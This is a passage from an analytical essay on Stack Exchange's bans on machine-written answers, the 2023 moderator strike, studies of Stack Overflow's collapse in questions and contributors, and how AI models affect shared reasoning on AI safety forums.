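The bans seem to have reduced the number of machine-written answers. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, ran a detector over about 230,000 answers posted to the network between 30 November 2022 and 8 April 2023. It rated 3.6% of them more than 90% likely to be machine-written. Before the bans, this share was about the same on sites that later adopted one and sites that didn't. Afterwards it fell sharply on the sites with bans and rose slightly on the others. The detector was an early one,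 so some of the 3.6% may be human-written, but false positives alone wouldn't make the two groups diverge. Part of the fall could still come from people rewording a model's answers to look human.

### What the company told moderators

On 29 May 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop acting on most suspected machine-written posts. The next day it published a version of this instruction that asked them to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone. Neither a detector's score nor a ChatGPT-like writing style was enough any more. The company admitted that most earlier suspensions would have failed this standard.

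*Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a notice on the network's site for system administrators, stated that machine-written posts were now allowed if they met the site's other rules. Moderators could still remove an answer for being bad, but they would have to work out what was wrong with it, which takes much longer than recognising a machine's writing style. Several moderators said that the private instructions also stopped them from deleting posts, and that they weren't allowed to publish those instructions.

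The company mainly argued that too many innocent people were losing their accounts. Philippe Beaudette, its vice president of community, told IT Brew that the company's tests of detectors had found an "alarmingly high rate of false positives" (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023). He also linked the use of detectors to a steep rise in suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before.

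One moderator's summary put the false-positive rate at possibly 30%. A user noted in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023) that the company had tested only 500 posts, and guessed that the detection services limited how many it could submit. A sample of 500 is too small to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it is large enough to reject a detector that wrongly flags about 30% of human posts, because the margin of error would be about four percentage points.

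Another user wanted to estimate the amount of machine-written text by comparing detector scores for old and new posts. The first user replied that machine-written posts were too rare for this to work. If a detector flags 30% of human answers and every machine-written one, and 2% of new answers are machine-written, the flagged share rises only from 30% to 31.4%. A slight change in how people write could hide that difference.

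Moderators answered that detectors had never played a large part in their decisions, so the company also needed evidence that the moderators' judgement was poor to justify the new policy. Stack Overflow saves drafts while people type, which let staff see who had pasted in a large block of text. Pasting jumped after ChatGPT's release, then returned to its old level by about 1 May 2023. But moderators were still suspending frequent answerers at a high rate, and when people appealed, staff couldn't confirm the grounds for an unusual number of the suspensions.

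If machine-written answers had become that rare, a growing share of suspensions would have been mistakes even if moderators judged as well as before. But pasting is a rough measure of machine writing, because some people write their answers in another program and paste them in, while others may retype a model's answer. A suspension may also be correct even if staff can't confirm it. One moderator who had seen the company's data said it contained no confirmed cases of unfair suspension.

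The company also suspected that moderators' rules of thumb were biased for or against people from particular countries. This was plausible because detectors of that period did worse on essays by non-native English speakers, and people who judge by style may do the same. Some moderators took this as an accusation of racism, and Beaudette apologised for it in August.

### The strike and the agreement

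Moderators went on strike on 5 June 2023. By 9 June, more than 1,100 people had signed their open letter, including 127 of the network's 538 official moderators, IT Brew reported. The company played down the moderators' involvement, putting it at 22%. Mithical, a moderator who helped write the letter, said the 127 made up the majority of the network's most active teams. The strikers also switched off SmokeDetector, a volunteer-run program that finds spam, and advertisements that usually disappeared within minutes often stayed up for half an hour or more.

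The strike was about more than machine-written text. In 2019 the company had dismissed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning, and in 2023 it stopped publishing the regular copies of the archive that let anyone reuse the network's answers. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that if the same quarrel over AI had happened in 2015, it probably wouldn't have led to a strike.

The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange then withdrew the May policy and put an interim one in its place, which works as follows:

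1. A moderator may act on a suspected post if it shows one "strong" sign of machine writing or several "weak" ones from an agreed list.
2. The moderator doesn't have to file this evidence each time, but must be able to produce it if the company's staff ask.
3. Some kinds of evidence never count, however many of them a moderator has.

The list is secret. The company was willing to publish it, but the moderators' negotiators asked it not to, because people could use the list to disguise their posts. As a result, a user who loses an account can't check whether the moderator followed the rules and has to rely on the company's staff to do it.

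The company also agreed to warn people about the ban when they paste text into the answer box. The warning takes little effort to add, accuses nobody, and reaches newcomers who have never read the site's policies. According to DevClass, the agreement also changed how the company communicates with moderators and created a process for cases where the company appears to have broken its agreement with them. Beaudette promised "best efforts" to keep to both the letter and the spirit of the deal, as quoted by a user in *Timeline for Moderation strike* (2023).

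One moderator wrote that, apart from the length of suspensions, things were pretty much back to how they had been. The strikers had therefore won most of what they wanted on AI. Some contributors left anyway, many of them for Codidact, a similar site owned by a non-profit. One of the people behind the move told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

Stack Overflow has kept its ban, which covers questions as well as answers, while the company has developed its own AI features. One is Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents write the posts. Another is Answer Assistant, an experiment on other sites in the network whose moderators have agreed to take part. As DevClass reported in *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, a model drafts an answer, which stays hidden until people on the site have "verified, edited and curated" it. Each site can limit the experiment,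 for example to older or unanswered questions.

This is close to Gwern's rule that a person must improve AI text before posting it. The company accepts a checked machine-written answer if it comes through the company's own tool, Answer Assistant, on a site that has agreed to it. A Stack Overflow user who checks ChatGPT's answer just as carefully and posts it still breaks the rules. The difference is defensible because moderators can see the checking in Answer Assistant but would have to take the user's word for it.

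### Fewer posts on Stack Overflow

*Unraveling the Impact* (Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, first circulated in 2023) compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a subreddit that the ban didn't cover. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on AskProgramming from the change on Stack Overflow after the ban, on the assumption that the two forums would otherwise have changed by the same amount. For example, if the average answer grew by 10 words on Stack Overflow and 4 on AskProgramming, the estimated effect of the ban would be 6 words.

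After the ban, Stack Overflow users posted fewer questions and answers than this comparison predicted, and a further analysis suggested that fewer people made a first contribution. Answers became longer, more complex and more positive in tone, and received more upvotes. The researchers found no such change in the questions.

The researchers think this happens because people who can't use AI text work harder to show that they know the subject. A programmer might explain why a fix works, for example, instead of pasting in two lines of code. The researchers tested this idea by giving 440 participants a hypothetical scenario, and found that contributors tried to show more knowledge when AI-generated content was restricted.

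Another possible explanation is that moderators missed a lot of ChatGPT's answers. These also tend to be long, formal and cheerful, so they would have changed the averages in the same direction. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate this effect from the ban's, because Stack Overflow announced the ban less than a week after ChatGPT came out, and nearly any period before the ban is also a period before ChatGPT. The experiment makes it less likely that missed answers are the whole explanation, although people may take more trouble in a hypothetical scenario than they do in their ordinary work.

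The rise in upvotes has several possible causes too. Moderators may have removed bad answers, or the remaining authors may have written better ones. Newcomers may also have stopped posting, which would have improved the average answer even if nobody else wrote differently.

Borwankar and colleagues also used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 as an independent check, and report that it supports their findings. Italy's ban is useful because it came months after ChatGPT's release, when people had grown used to having it. But it made ChatGPT itself hard to use, whereas Stack Overflow only prohibited posting its answers. Italian programmers who couldn't ask the chatbot therefore had more reason to ask on Stack Overflow, which the site's own ban didn't give them. This makes the Italian case better evidence about how people write without a model than about whether a forum's ban drives them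 away.

### More questions on smaller sites

Ma, He and colleagues studied the same network and found that bans increased the number of questions. They matched 15 of the sites that had adopted a ban with 85 that hadn't, using features such as age, number of questions and whether the site covered science and technology. They compared the two groups week by week from ChatGPT's release to 8 April 2023.

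The number of questions rose by about 13% after a ban on machine-written text. The number of answers per question didn't change, but people got a satisfactory answer more slowly. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%.

| Sites | Change in questions | Change in share with an accepted answer within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | +13% | −3.3 points |
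| Science and technology | +6%, possibly chance | −0.7 points, possibly chance |
| Other subjects | +22% | −6.7 points |
| ChatGPT less reliable | +22% | −0.5 points, possibly chance |
| ChatGPT more reliable | +5%, possibly chance | −5.1 points |

To measure reliability, the researchers had ChatGPT answer 1,612 questions from across the network. Two people with graduate-level expertise compared each answer with the one the asker had accepted and rated it from 1 to 5. The average was 3.4, and the researchers split the sites at the median. They explain the pattern by arguing that a ban makes a forum more attractive where ChatGPT is often wrong, because people can expect better answers than the chatbot's, but mainly removes a fast way of answering where ChatGPT is usually right.

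The researchers also concluded that bans attract questions on sites where people value social contact, which they measured by how many socially relevant words the questions contained, but the evidence for this is weaker. Questions rose by 11% on the more social sites and by 14% on the others, and the second figure didn't count as a clear rise only because the estimate was more uncertain. The researchers' own test found no reliable difference between the two groups.

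On sites outside science and technology, questions and answers became longer, more subjective and more social in their vocabulary. More of them came from experienced users. Longer questions take longer to answer, so replies may have slowed partly because people were asking harder questions.

The extra questions didn't lead to more quick solutions. For example, a site on literature or cooking might get 100 questions a week, about 20 of which have an accepted answer within eight hours. After a ban, it would get 122 questions, but only about 16 would have an accepted answer that fast. Some of the lost quick acceptances may have been of wrong answers, though, since Kabir and colleagues found that people often miss errors in answers.

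A typical site in the sample received only about 15 questions a week, so a 13% rise means two more questions. When the researchers used a newer method that better handles bans starting on different dates, they could no longer tell the overall rise from chance. They still found a rise of about 17% outside science and technology, and a fall in quick answers there.

Questions may have risen after the ban because the announcement encouraged regular users, not because visitors noticed better answers. The rise appeared only on sites where people had already been discussing AI text, and experienced users asked more of the questions. Regulars would have seen the announcement on a site's discussion pages, but casual visitors wouldn't have. Only 3.6% of answers looked machine-written before the ban, so visitors would have had little improvement to notice.

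### Why the studies disagree about the number of posts

The two teams studied different sites. The busiest of the 15 sites in Ma, He and colleagues' sample received about 525 questions in its busiest week. Stack Overflow received far more, so it can't have been in the sample. The rise in questions came from sites about culture, everyday life and the arts. For science and technology sites, the estimate was +6%, but it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 21%, so a modest fall on Stack Overflow wouldn't contradict it.

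The studies also use different comparison groups. Ma, He and colleagues compared sites that shared a design and an owner and all faced competition from ChatGPT. The bans started on different dates, so an event in any one week was less likely to look like the effect of a ban. Borwankar and colleagues had only one site with a ban, which began at almost the same time as ChatGPT's release, and they used a Reddit forum to estimate what would have happened without the ban.

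The comparison works only if ChatGPT affected both forums equally, and it probably didn't. Burtch, Lee and Chen found in 2024 that ChatGPT took questions away from communities with weak social ties but not from those with strong ones, and Stack Overflow discourages the kind of conversation that is central to Reddit. If ChatGPT reduced questions by 20% on Stack Overflow and by 5% on AskProgramming, and the ban had no effect, someone relying on the comparison would wrongly blame the ban for a fall of 15 percentage points.

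But in 2024, Wang and Zheng also found fewer questions and answers after the ban, in a group of communities that Stack Overflow dominated. They think people answered less because they could no longer use a model to save time, and others then asked less because they expected fewer answers. This could easily have happened, but their study also has difficulty separating the ban's effect from the long fall in Stack Overflow's questions, which had other causes.

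The finding that bans increase questions on some smaller, non-technical sites is therefore more convincing than the finding that Stack Overflow's ban reduced them. Both teams also found that answers became longer after a ban, and either more complex or more personal. This finding is better supported because it appeared with two different comparison groups and in an experiment. Neither team's result shows that the answers were more often correct.

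The strike doesn't provide another clear test of the bans, even though moderators barely enforced them for about two months in mid-2023. Ma, He and colleagues' data end in April of that year, before the strike. The strike also let in ordinary spam and kept many regular contributors away, so a drop in quality during those weeks could have had many causes.

### Would a ban have the same effects now?

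Both teams measured people's reactions to ChatGPT as it was in 2022 and early 2023. Stack Overflow banned its answers because they were wrong too often, and a good model in late 2026 is wrong much less often. Ma, He and colleagues expected better reasoning models to narrow the gap between technical and other subjects, and they advised caution about applying their results to later systems.

If that explanation is right, better models make a ban less useful. More sites would now resemble the ones where ChatGPT was reliable, and where a ban slowed down answers without clearly bringing in more questions. On a technical site, a ban might now reduce quick answers more than it did in 2023, when people had to check or rewrite most of what a model gave them.

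But the explanation doesn't account for what people do before they come to the forum. In early 2023, many of them had never used a chatbot, so a pasted answer could give them something new. Someone who posts on Stack Overflow today has quite possibly asked a model already and found that its answer didn't work. A ban does this person little harm, because they could already get a fast answer from the model, and it spares them from reading the same wrong answer again.

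Ma, He and colleagues suggest a mixed policy, in which a site marks simple, factual questions as open to AI answers and reserves complex or personal ones for people. This would allow AI answers where they are most likely to be right, but people need a forum least for those questions because a chatbot can answer them directly. A site might still want the answers for its archive, where later visitors could find one that somebody has tested.

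The best detectors now make far fewer of the mistakes that Stack Overflow complained of in 2023. They remain weak on short answers and code, so its moderators still have to rely partly on other signs.

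## Why did Stack Overflow's questions fall, and who stopped contributing?

Any effect the ban had on the number of posts on Stack Overflow was small compared with the later decline. Programmers asked about 109,000 questions there in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fewer than 1,000 in September 2026. ChatGPT and its successors explain most of this fall. But the number of questions had been declining for years before ChatGPT's release, and people on Reddit kept asking one another for help.

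### The monthly count

Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a tool for searching a copy of the site's database. PPC Land published a long series of these counts in August 2026, and *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) added newer ones in October.

| Month | New questions | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,204 | August 2026 |
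| November 2022 | 109,120 | October 2026 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | August 2026 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | August 2026 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | August 2026 |
| July 2026 | 1,442, later 1,175 | August and October 2026 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 | October 2026 |
| September 2026 | 969 | October 2026 |

September was the lowest full month in either series, apart from July 2008, when a private trial of the site produced four questions. October had 808 questions by the 24th, a pace that would bring the month's total to a little over 1,000.

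Other published figures for the same months differ, mostly because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions. The July 2026 total was 1,442 in early August, 1,304 in a mid-August report by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, and 1,175 in late October, a drop of nearly a fifth in under three months. The March 2014 total fell by only 35 over the same period, because moderators and users had deleted most of that month's unwanted questions years earlier.

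The latest month's count also looks too high next to earlier months, because people have had less time to delete its questions. In early August, July appeared to have 34% more questions than June, but by the middle of August the gap had shrunk to 22%. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave an early count of 3,862 questions for December 2025, a fall of 78% in a year. By August 2026, deletions had cut the December total to 3,314, which makes the fall 81.5%.

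Some charts end with an incomplete month, which can exaggerate the decline. The query behind PPC Land's series returned 40 questions for August 2026 because it ran just after the month began.

A few figures are wrong or out of date. PPC Land wrote that the monthly total had fallen below 50,000 by January 2026, although its own series gives 2,910 for that month. In July 2026, The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) put the fall since ChatGPT's release at nearly 76%, which would have been right at some point in 2024. By July 2026 the fall was almost 99%. Cornelißen gives 4,166 questions for December 2025 and 1,705 for June 2026. Both are far above the earlier counts, and deletions can't explain the difference because they only lower a total. Cornelißen's article carries a note that AI helped to edit or write it, though a person could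 have made the same mistake. Its September figure is more credible, since it agrees with the headline of a late October Hacker News discussion about "fewer than 1000 questions a month".

### A decline older than ChatGPT

Sources disagree on when the decline began. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* puts it at around 2014, the year monthly questions peaked. But the yearly total peaked in 2016, at 2.18 million, and stayed above two million until 2017. A former answerer's blog post, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, dates the sustained fall to March 2018, when questions were down 14.2% from a year earlier. By November 2022, the monthly total was 47% below its peak.

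Many programmers blame strict moderation. Joel Spolsky wanted each question to appear only once, and from 2014 moderators became quicker to close duplicates and questions they considered poor. They could close a newcomer's question within minutes and link to an eight-year-old thread about a slightly different problem. In 2018 Jay Hanlon, a vice president at the company, admitted that too many people found the site "a hostile or elitist place". A study of 968 posts by new users, cited by PPC Land, found that 49% met at least one obstacle, such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score.

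The number of questions would have fallen somewhat even with friendlier moderators. Stack Overflow accepts each question only once, so fewer are left to ask as its archive grows, although new software keeps leading to new ones.

Stack Overflow's yearly question total was already falling between 2020 and 2022, from 1.86 million to 1.34 million, or by about 260,000 a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, programmers would have asked roughly 558,000 questions in 2025. They asked 108,981, which is 80% fewer. Using a more careful method, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that, three years after ChatGPT's release, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80% below their earlier trend.

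This calculation likely overstates the effect of the older causes. The trend starts from a high point because the pandemic made 2020 unusually busy, and a straight line this steep would reach zero by about 2028.

Strict moderation can't explain why the fall became much steeper from late 2022, because moderators hadn't suddenly become stricter about questions. But it may have made the fall larger, since a programmer who expects to be told off for asking a duplicate has more reason to switch to a chatbot that will answer politely in seconds.

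The fall also accelerated as AI tools spread. The yearly total dropped by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. AI assistants are now also built into code editors, so developers no longer have to describe a problem in a way that a stranger could understand, which was most of the work of asking on Stack Overflow.

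### The first six months after ChatGPT

Two trends that move together don't prove that one caused the other. The best-known attempt to isolate ChatGPT's effect is by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to use the chatbot:

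- Mathematics, a Stack Exchange site for university-level questions
- MathOverflow, for research mathematicians
- the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow
- Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers

The free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics in early 2023, and OpenAI did not offer it in Russia or China, though people could reach it by disguising their location. The researchers counted the questions and answers on all five sites for 48 weeks before the release and 25 weeks after it, and fitted the equation

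log(posts on site *p* in week *t*) = *α*ₚ + *λ*ₜ + *β* × *D*ₚₜ + error

Here *α*ₚ allows for each site's usual size, and *λ*ₜ for anything that affected every site in a given week, such as a holiday. *D*ₚₜ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures how far Stack Overflow then departed from the other sites. The estimate of *β* was −0.163. Since the equation uses logarithms, this means a fall of 1 − *e*^(−0.163), or 15%.

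That figure is the average over the whole period. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and by the end of April 2023 it had settled at around 25%, the figure most people quote. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by more, from about 60,000 to 40,000, but part of that decline also appeared on the other sites. The average effect on questions alone was 10%, so answers fell more than questions. By the usual standard, the effect on questions could have been chance.

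The researchers call the 25% estimate a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. The estimate could also be too high, because Stack Overflow's ban, which began almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, may have caused some of the fall.

Without ChatGPT, it is harder to explain why posts fell more for some programming languages than for others. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell especially sharply. Across 69 subjects, posts tended to fall more for languages with more projects on GitHub, which give a model more examples to learn from. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on graphics cards, may even have risen as people became interested in building AI software. Questions about popular languages started running out faster in the month ChatGPT appeared, which one would not expect from their having the fullest archives, although that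 could explain why their questions would run out first.

Evidence on individual programmers points the same way but is weak. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to post weekly than similar people who didn't use it. The survey recruited people through Stack Overflow and related sites, so it would have missed many of those who had left.

### Why Reddit didn't lose its questions

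If chatbots simply replace human help, other forums should have lost questions too. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tracked monthly posts in 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or procedures, including r/legaladvice, r/personalfinance, r/techsupport, r/AskProgramming and r/learnpython. They compared these with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where people mostly post photographs and talk about their projects. To account for seasonal swings, they compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same six months a year earlier.

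Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.4% to +13.5%. The result is compatible with no change or a small fall, but not with a fall close to 25%.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates on which nothing comparable had happened. A sound method should find no effect on such dates, and theirs found almost none on average. The check was most clearly useful for a third group of communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask questions out of curiosity. Posts there fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but this is not clear evidence of an effect, because they had been falling by about 18% a year, relative to the hobby communities, since well before the release.

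On single dates, though, the estimates for the informational communities ranged from about −12% to +10%. Ordinary drift can produce a sizeable false result, so the lower limit of −3.4% probably understates the uncertainty a little.

Machine-written posts could have hidden a loss of human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector over 274,411 posts and estimated that the machine-written share had risen by two or three percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones. That share would have had to rise by about five points to hide even the 8.3% decline that an earlier study found in Reddit's advice communities. They found no such rise in comments, but that result is weaker because their detectors could hardly recognise comments by some of the newer models.

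They also looked at 2024 and 2025, when far more people used chatbots, and found 24% more posts than in 2021 and 2022, again relative to the hobby communities. They don't attribute the increase to ChatGPT. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and changes in search may have sent Reddit more visitors.

Ibrahim and Zaki think the disagreement among earlier studies could come entirely from this kind of drift. They write that none of those studies used a comparison group of communities that AI couldn't easily replace, measured over the same months. This is unfair to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who chose their four comparison sites because AI couldn't easily replace them. Three of the four also belong to the Stack Exchange network. Their comparison is still open to the criticism that whole websites can drift apart for reasons unrelated to AI. Such drift might account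 for part of a 25% gap in 2023, but it can't plausibly account for a fall of almost 99% by 2026.

The two findings are compatible because the sites differ in ways that matter. Stack Overflow's strict rules give someone with a borderline question a reason to try a model first, as Ibrahim and Zaki suggest. Reddit also offers things a model can't supply. Someone deciding whether to accept a landlord's offer may want to hear from tenants who have been through it, and other users can ask about the details, whereas someone with a faulty line of code mostly wants it to work. Programming was also one of ChatGPT's strongest subjects in early 2023, and programmers were among the first to use it.

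Reddit's programming communities make up a small part of the 26, so they could have declined without it showing in the Reddit average. But Burtch, Lee and Chen found no decline in Reddit's developer communities, which suggests that the type of forum matters as well as the subject.

### The questions that remain

Han and colleagues examined how the remaining questions had changed. Four people sorted 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. The researchers checked an AI classifier against the 124 questions on which all four agreed, then used it to sort 54,600 Python questions from November 2020 to November 2025.

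Basic questions made up 33.5% of Stack Overflow's questions before ChatGPT and 6.7% three years after its release. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic and intermediate questions disappeared mainly from subjects with a large archive, as one would expect if people were instead asking models trained on that archive.

These figures are shares, so they don't show that the number of advanced questions rose. The site's monthly question total fell by 97% from November 2022 to December 2025. If Python questions fell equally fast, about 30 would remain for every 1,000 asked before. Basic questions would have fallen from 335 to about 2, and advanced questions from 150 to about 16. That is a drop of almost 90% in advanced questions, even though their share rose from 15% to about half.

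A second measure showed a smaller change. Han and colleagues counted the branches and loops in posted code in 13 languages and found it only 4.9% more complex than the earlier trend predicted. But a question can be hard for other reasons, such as a conflict between two libraries. The classifier may also have rated questions about unfamiliar new tools as advanced.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues saw little of this in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. The share of questions with a negative score didn't fall, so ChatGPT wasn't replacing only the worst questions. But votes are a poor measure of difficulty, and models in early 2023 still failed at many questions that later ones could answer.

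Beginners who ask a model get an answer sooner, and nobody scolds them. But many people started contributing by answering simple questions, and very few such questions are now asked.

### Who stopped contributing

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland studied 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and circulated the results as a working paper in July 2026. The News International reported that the site was disproportionately losing its most skilled contributors. According to Huxiu's more precise account, low-reputation users had always left faster than high-reputation users, but from 2022 the departure rate of high-reputation users rose and gradually caught up with everyone else's.

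High-reputation users can start leaving at a much higher rate without becoming more likely to leave than low-reputation users. Suppose that 2% of high-reputation users and 6% of low-reputation users leave each month, and that the first figure then rises to 6%. The site loses far more expertise than before, but both groups are now equally likely to leave.

Ching attributes the loss of expert contributors to "signal compression". Expert answers used to stand out, and that recognition rewarded people for years of work. Once a chatbot can produce answers that look just as good, experts get less recognition and leave. Ching expects the same to happen in classrooms and companies, and worries that fewer people will bother to become experts.

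The explanation is plausible, but a rising rate of departures doesn't establish it. If experts were already leaving faster early in 2022, ChatGPT can't have started the trend, because it wasn't released until November 30 of that year. Experts may also have left because there were fewer questions for them to answer. Someone who enjoys answering difficult database questions has little reason to visit a site that gets only a handful of them a week. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly suggest that answers get less attention when fewer developers use the site.

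Other findings fit signal compression poorly. Ma, He and colleagues found few machine-written answers on the smaller Stack Exchange sites even before the bans, so experts there had little machine-written competition. Kim and colleagues found that questioners at first accepted a slightly larger share of established answerers' posts after ChatGPT's release, so they could evidently still tell those answers from others. Expertise may have lost value elsewhere, though, for example if employers care less about a high reputation now that any applicant can get working code from a model. Ching's theory would gain support if experts also left subjects where the number of questions hadn't fallen.

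The comparison by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gives a different picture of who withdrew in the first six months:

| Author's earlier posts | Fall in posts relative to the comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1–10 | 22% |
| 11–100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

Users with some experience cut back most, more than the most prolific users did. In the two most experienced groups, answers fell more than questions. These figures describe posts, while Ching's describe people, so they can differ. If one prolific user leaves and another posts enough to make up for it, the number of posts stays the same even though the site has lost an expert.

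The small fall among first-time posters is mildly encouraging, because a forum needs new people to replace those who leave. But Burtch, Lee and Chen used a different method and found a sharp drop in posts by new users over roughly the same months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues couldn't explain the disagreement. It matters less now, because a site with 969 questions in a month can't be receiving many newcomers.

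### What a private answer leaves out

When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the answer usually stays in that person's chat history, where nobody else can correct it. On the site, other users can downvote a wrong answer, comment on it, or add a warning when a correct answer stops working in version 3 of the software. A chatbot's answer comes without those votes and comments, and the programmer may be the only person who ever checks it. Kabir and colleagues found that people miss many of the errors in chatbot answers even when they are looking for them.

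When someone gets an answer privately from an AI agent, the next person with the same problem can't find it. Cornelißen describes how this happens inside companies. When a strange fault came up, someone used to write the fix in the team's shared notes, often with a link to Stack Overflow. Now five colleagues each ask their own AI agent and get five slightly different answers. Stack Overflow for Agents and Mozilla.ai's cq are meant to reduce this waste.

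The public loses nothing when someone privately asks a question that the archive already answers well, and moderators would have closed the duplicate anyway. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates made up only 3% of posts. The archive still has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, all free to read, though it will go out of date as fewer people return to fix old answers or ask about new software.

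AI companies lose a source of training data as well. Han and colleagues point out that LLaMA, an early model from Meta, and The Pile, a public collection of training text, both drew on Stack Exchange. Models can also learn from what people type into chatbots, but the company that runs the chatbot owns that material. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this favours whoever already has the most users. A company with a popular chatbot can see which problems programmers bring to it and whether they come back to complain that the fix failed, which its competitors used to be able to learn from public pages.

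Models have become far better at programming in the same years that Stack Overflow lost nearly all its new questions, so the shortage hasn't visibly held them back so far. Developers can train them on code and documentation, and can run a model's code to test whether it works. It is less clear how models will learn about undocumented faults in a newly released library, since somebody has to run into those faults first and write about them publicly.

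### The company's reply

Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community responded to claims that the site was dead on 29 October 2026, in a post that Slashdot quotes at length. The executive argued that people writing such headlines had mistaken "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of the knowledge itself. Developers still ask advanced questions and use the site to check what AI tells them. An AI assistant's answer may also rely on something a person once posted on Stack Overflow. The company also sells private products to businesses, so its survival doesn't depend on the public site.

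The reply cites the company's own survey of more than 30,000 people. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% now visit less often for simple questions, and 16% visit more often to check the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than the year before. To find answers, 83% use a search engine and 70% ask an AI.

The company is right that a fall in questions isn't the same as a fall in use. The monthly question count doesn't measure how often people read old answers or whether models are trained on them. But the company's reply is about the use of existing posts, and people who visit to check a chatbot's source add nothing to the archive unless they also post. The claim about advanced questions holds for their share of all questions but, judging by the counts, very probably not for their number.

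Developers still trust people. In the 2025 survey, as Huxiu reports, three quarters said they would ask a person if they didn't trust an AI's answer. In 2026, 72% named coworkers as a source of specific answers. These conversations are also private. Much of what the company now sells is private too. Stack Internal collects what a business's employees know and makes it available to their colleagues and the business's AI agents.

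## What happens to shared reasoning in AI safety forums?

A programmer who copies a wrong answer from Stack Overflow usually finds out when the code fails. Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum have no similar test for an argument about whether a future AI system would hide its goals, so they depend much more on one another to find mistakes.

People on AI safety forums evaluate claims informally. Someone makes a claim, others challenge it in the comments, and people who know the subject vouch for it or object. The author then defends the claim, revises it or gives it up. Votes determine how many people see the exchange.

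The comments on one LessWrong post show the process working. Croissanthology (2026) warned in *Solar storms* that a large solar storm could destroy the huge transformers that power grids depend on. The post discussed how America could copy New Zealand's defences, and treated America's 3,000 utilities as the obstacle. A commenter replied that grid operators, not utilities, respond to emergencies, and that eight operators cover most of the country. Croissanthology agreed and corrected the post, but explained that the utilities still mattered because they would have to install the sensors.

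Most claims about how language models affect this process rest on argument or single cases. But researchers have measured one part of it fairly carefully, which is how well models judge research proposals.

### Independent judgements

Suppose five readers each judge whether an argument is sound. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

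10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If all five instead ask the same model, which is also right 70% of the time, and repeat its answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Accuracy falls even when only some readers use the model. If two readers repeat its answer and three think for themselves, the majority is right about 78% of the time. Once three repeat it, they form a majority on their own, so accuracy is back to 70% and the other two votes can't change the result.

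If a better model is right 90% of the time, five people who copy it do better than five independent readers, but their agreement is no longer evidence of how certain the answer is. Five independent readers are unanimous only about 17% of the time, and when they are, they are right almost 99% of the time. People who copy a model are always unanimous, even when it is wrong. Someone who sees five approving comments can't tell whether the commenters judged independently or copied a model.

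This is only arithmetic, and it overstates how independent human readers are. Users of a forum read the same essays and defer to the same well-known authors. They can also share a source without realising it. When Croissanthology looked for the cost of intellectual property theft, every source led back to a study by a single commission. The relevant question is whether models make people's judgements more alike than they already were.

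*IdeaTaste*, a related study (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), gave six models the literature available in 2025 and had them propose research in four fields. It then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in both the literature they cited and the ideas they proposed.

If forum users took their research ideas straight from these models, they would probably miss a lot of what their field was about to work on. But a proposal can also fail to match the published work because it is original. *IdeaTaste* compared models with people, so it doesn't show whether people who use a model end up with a narrower range of ideas than people who don't. A forum could test that by asking users to criticise the same post, half of them with a model's help, and counting how many different objections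 each half raised.

### Flattery and grand theories

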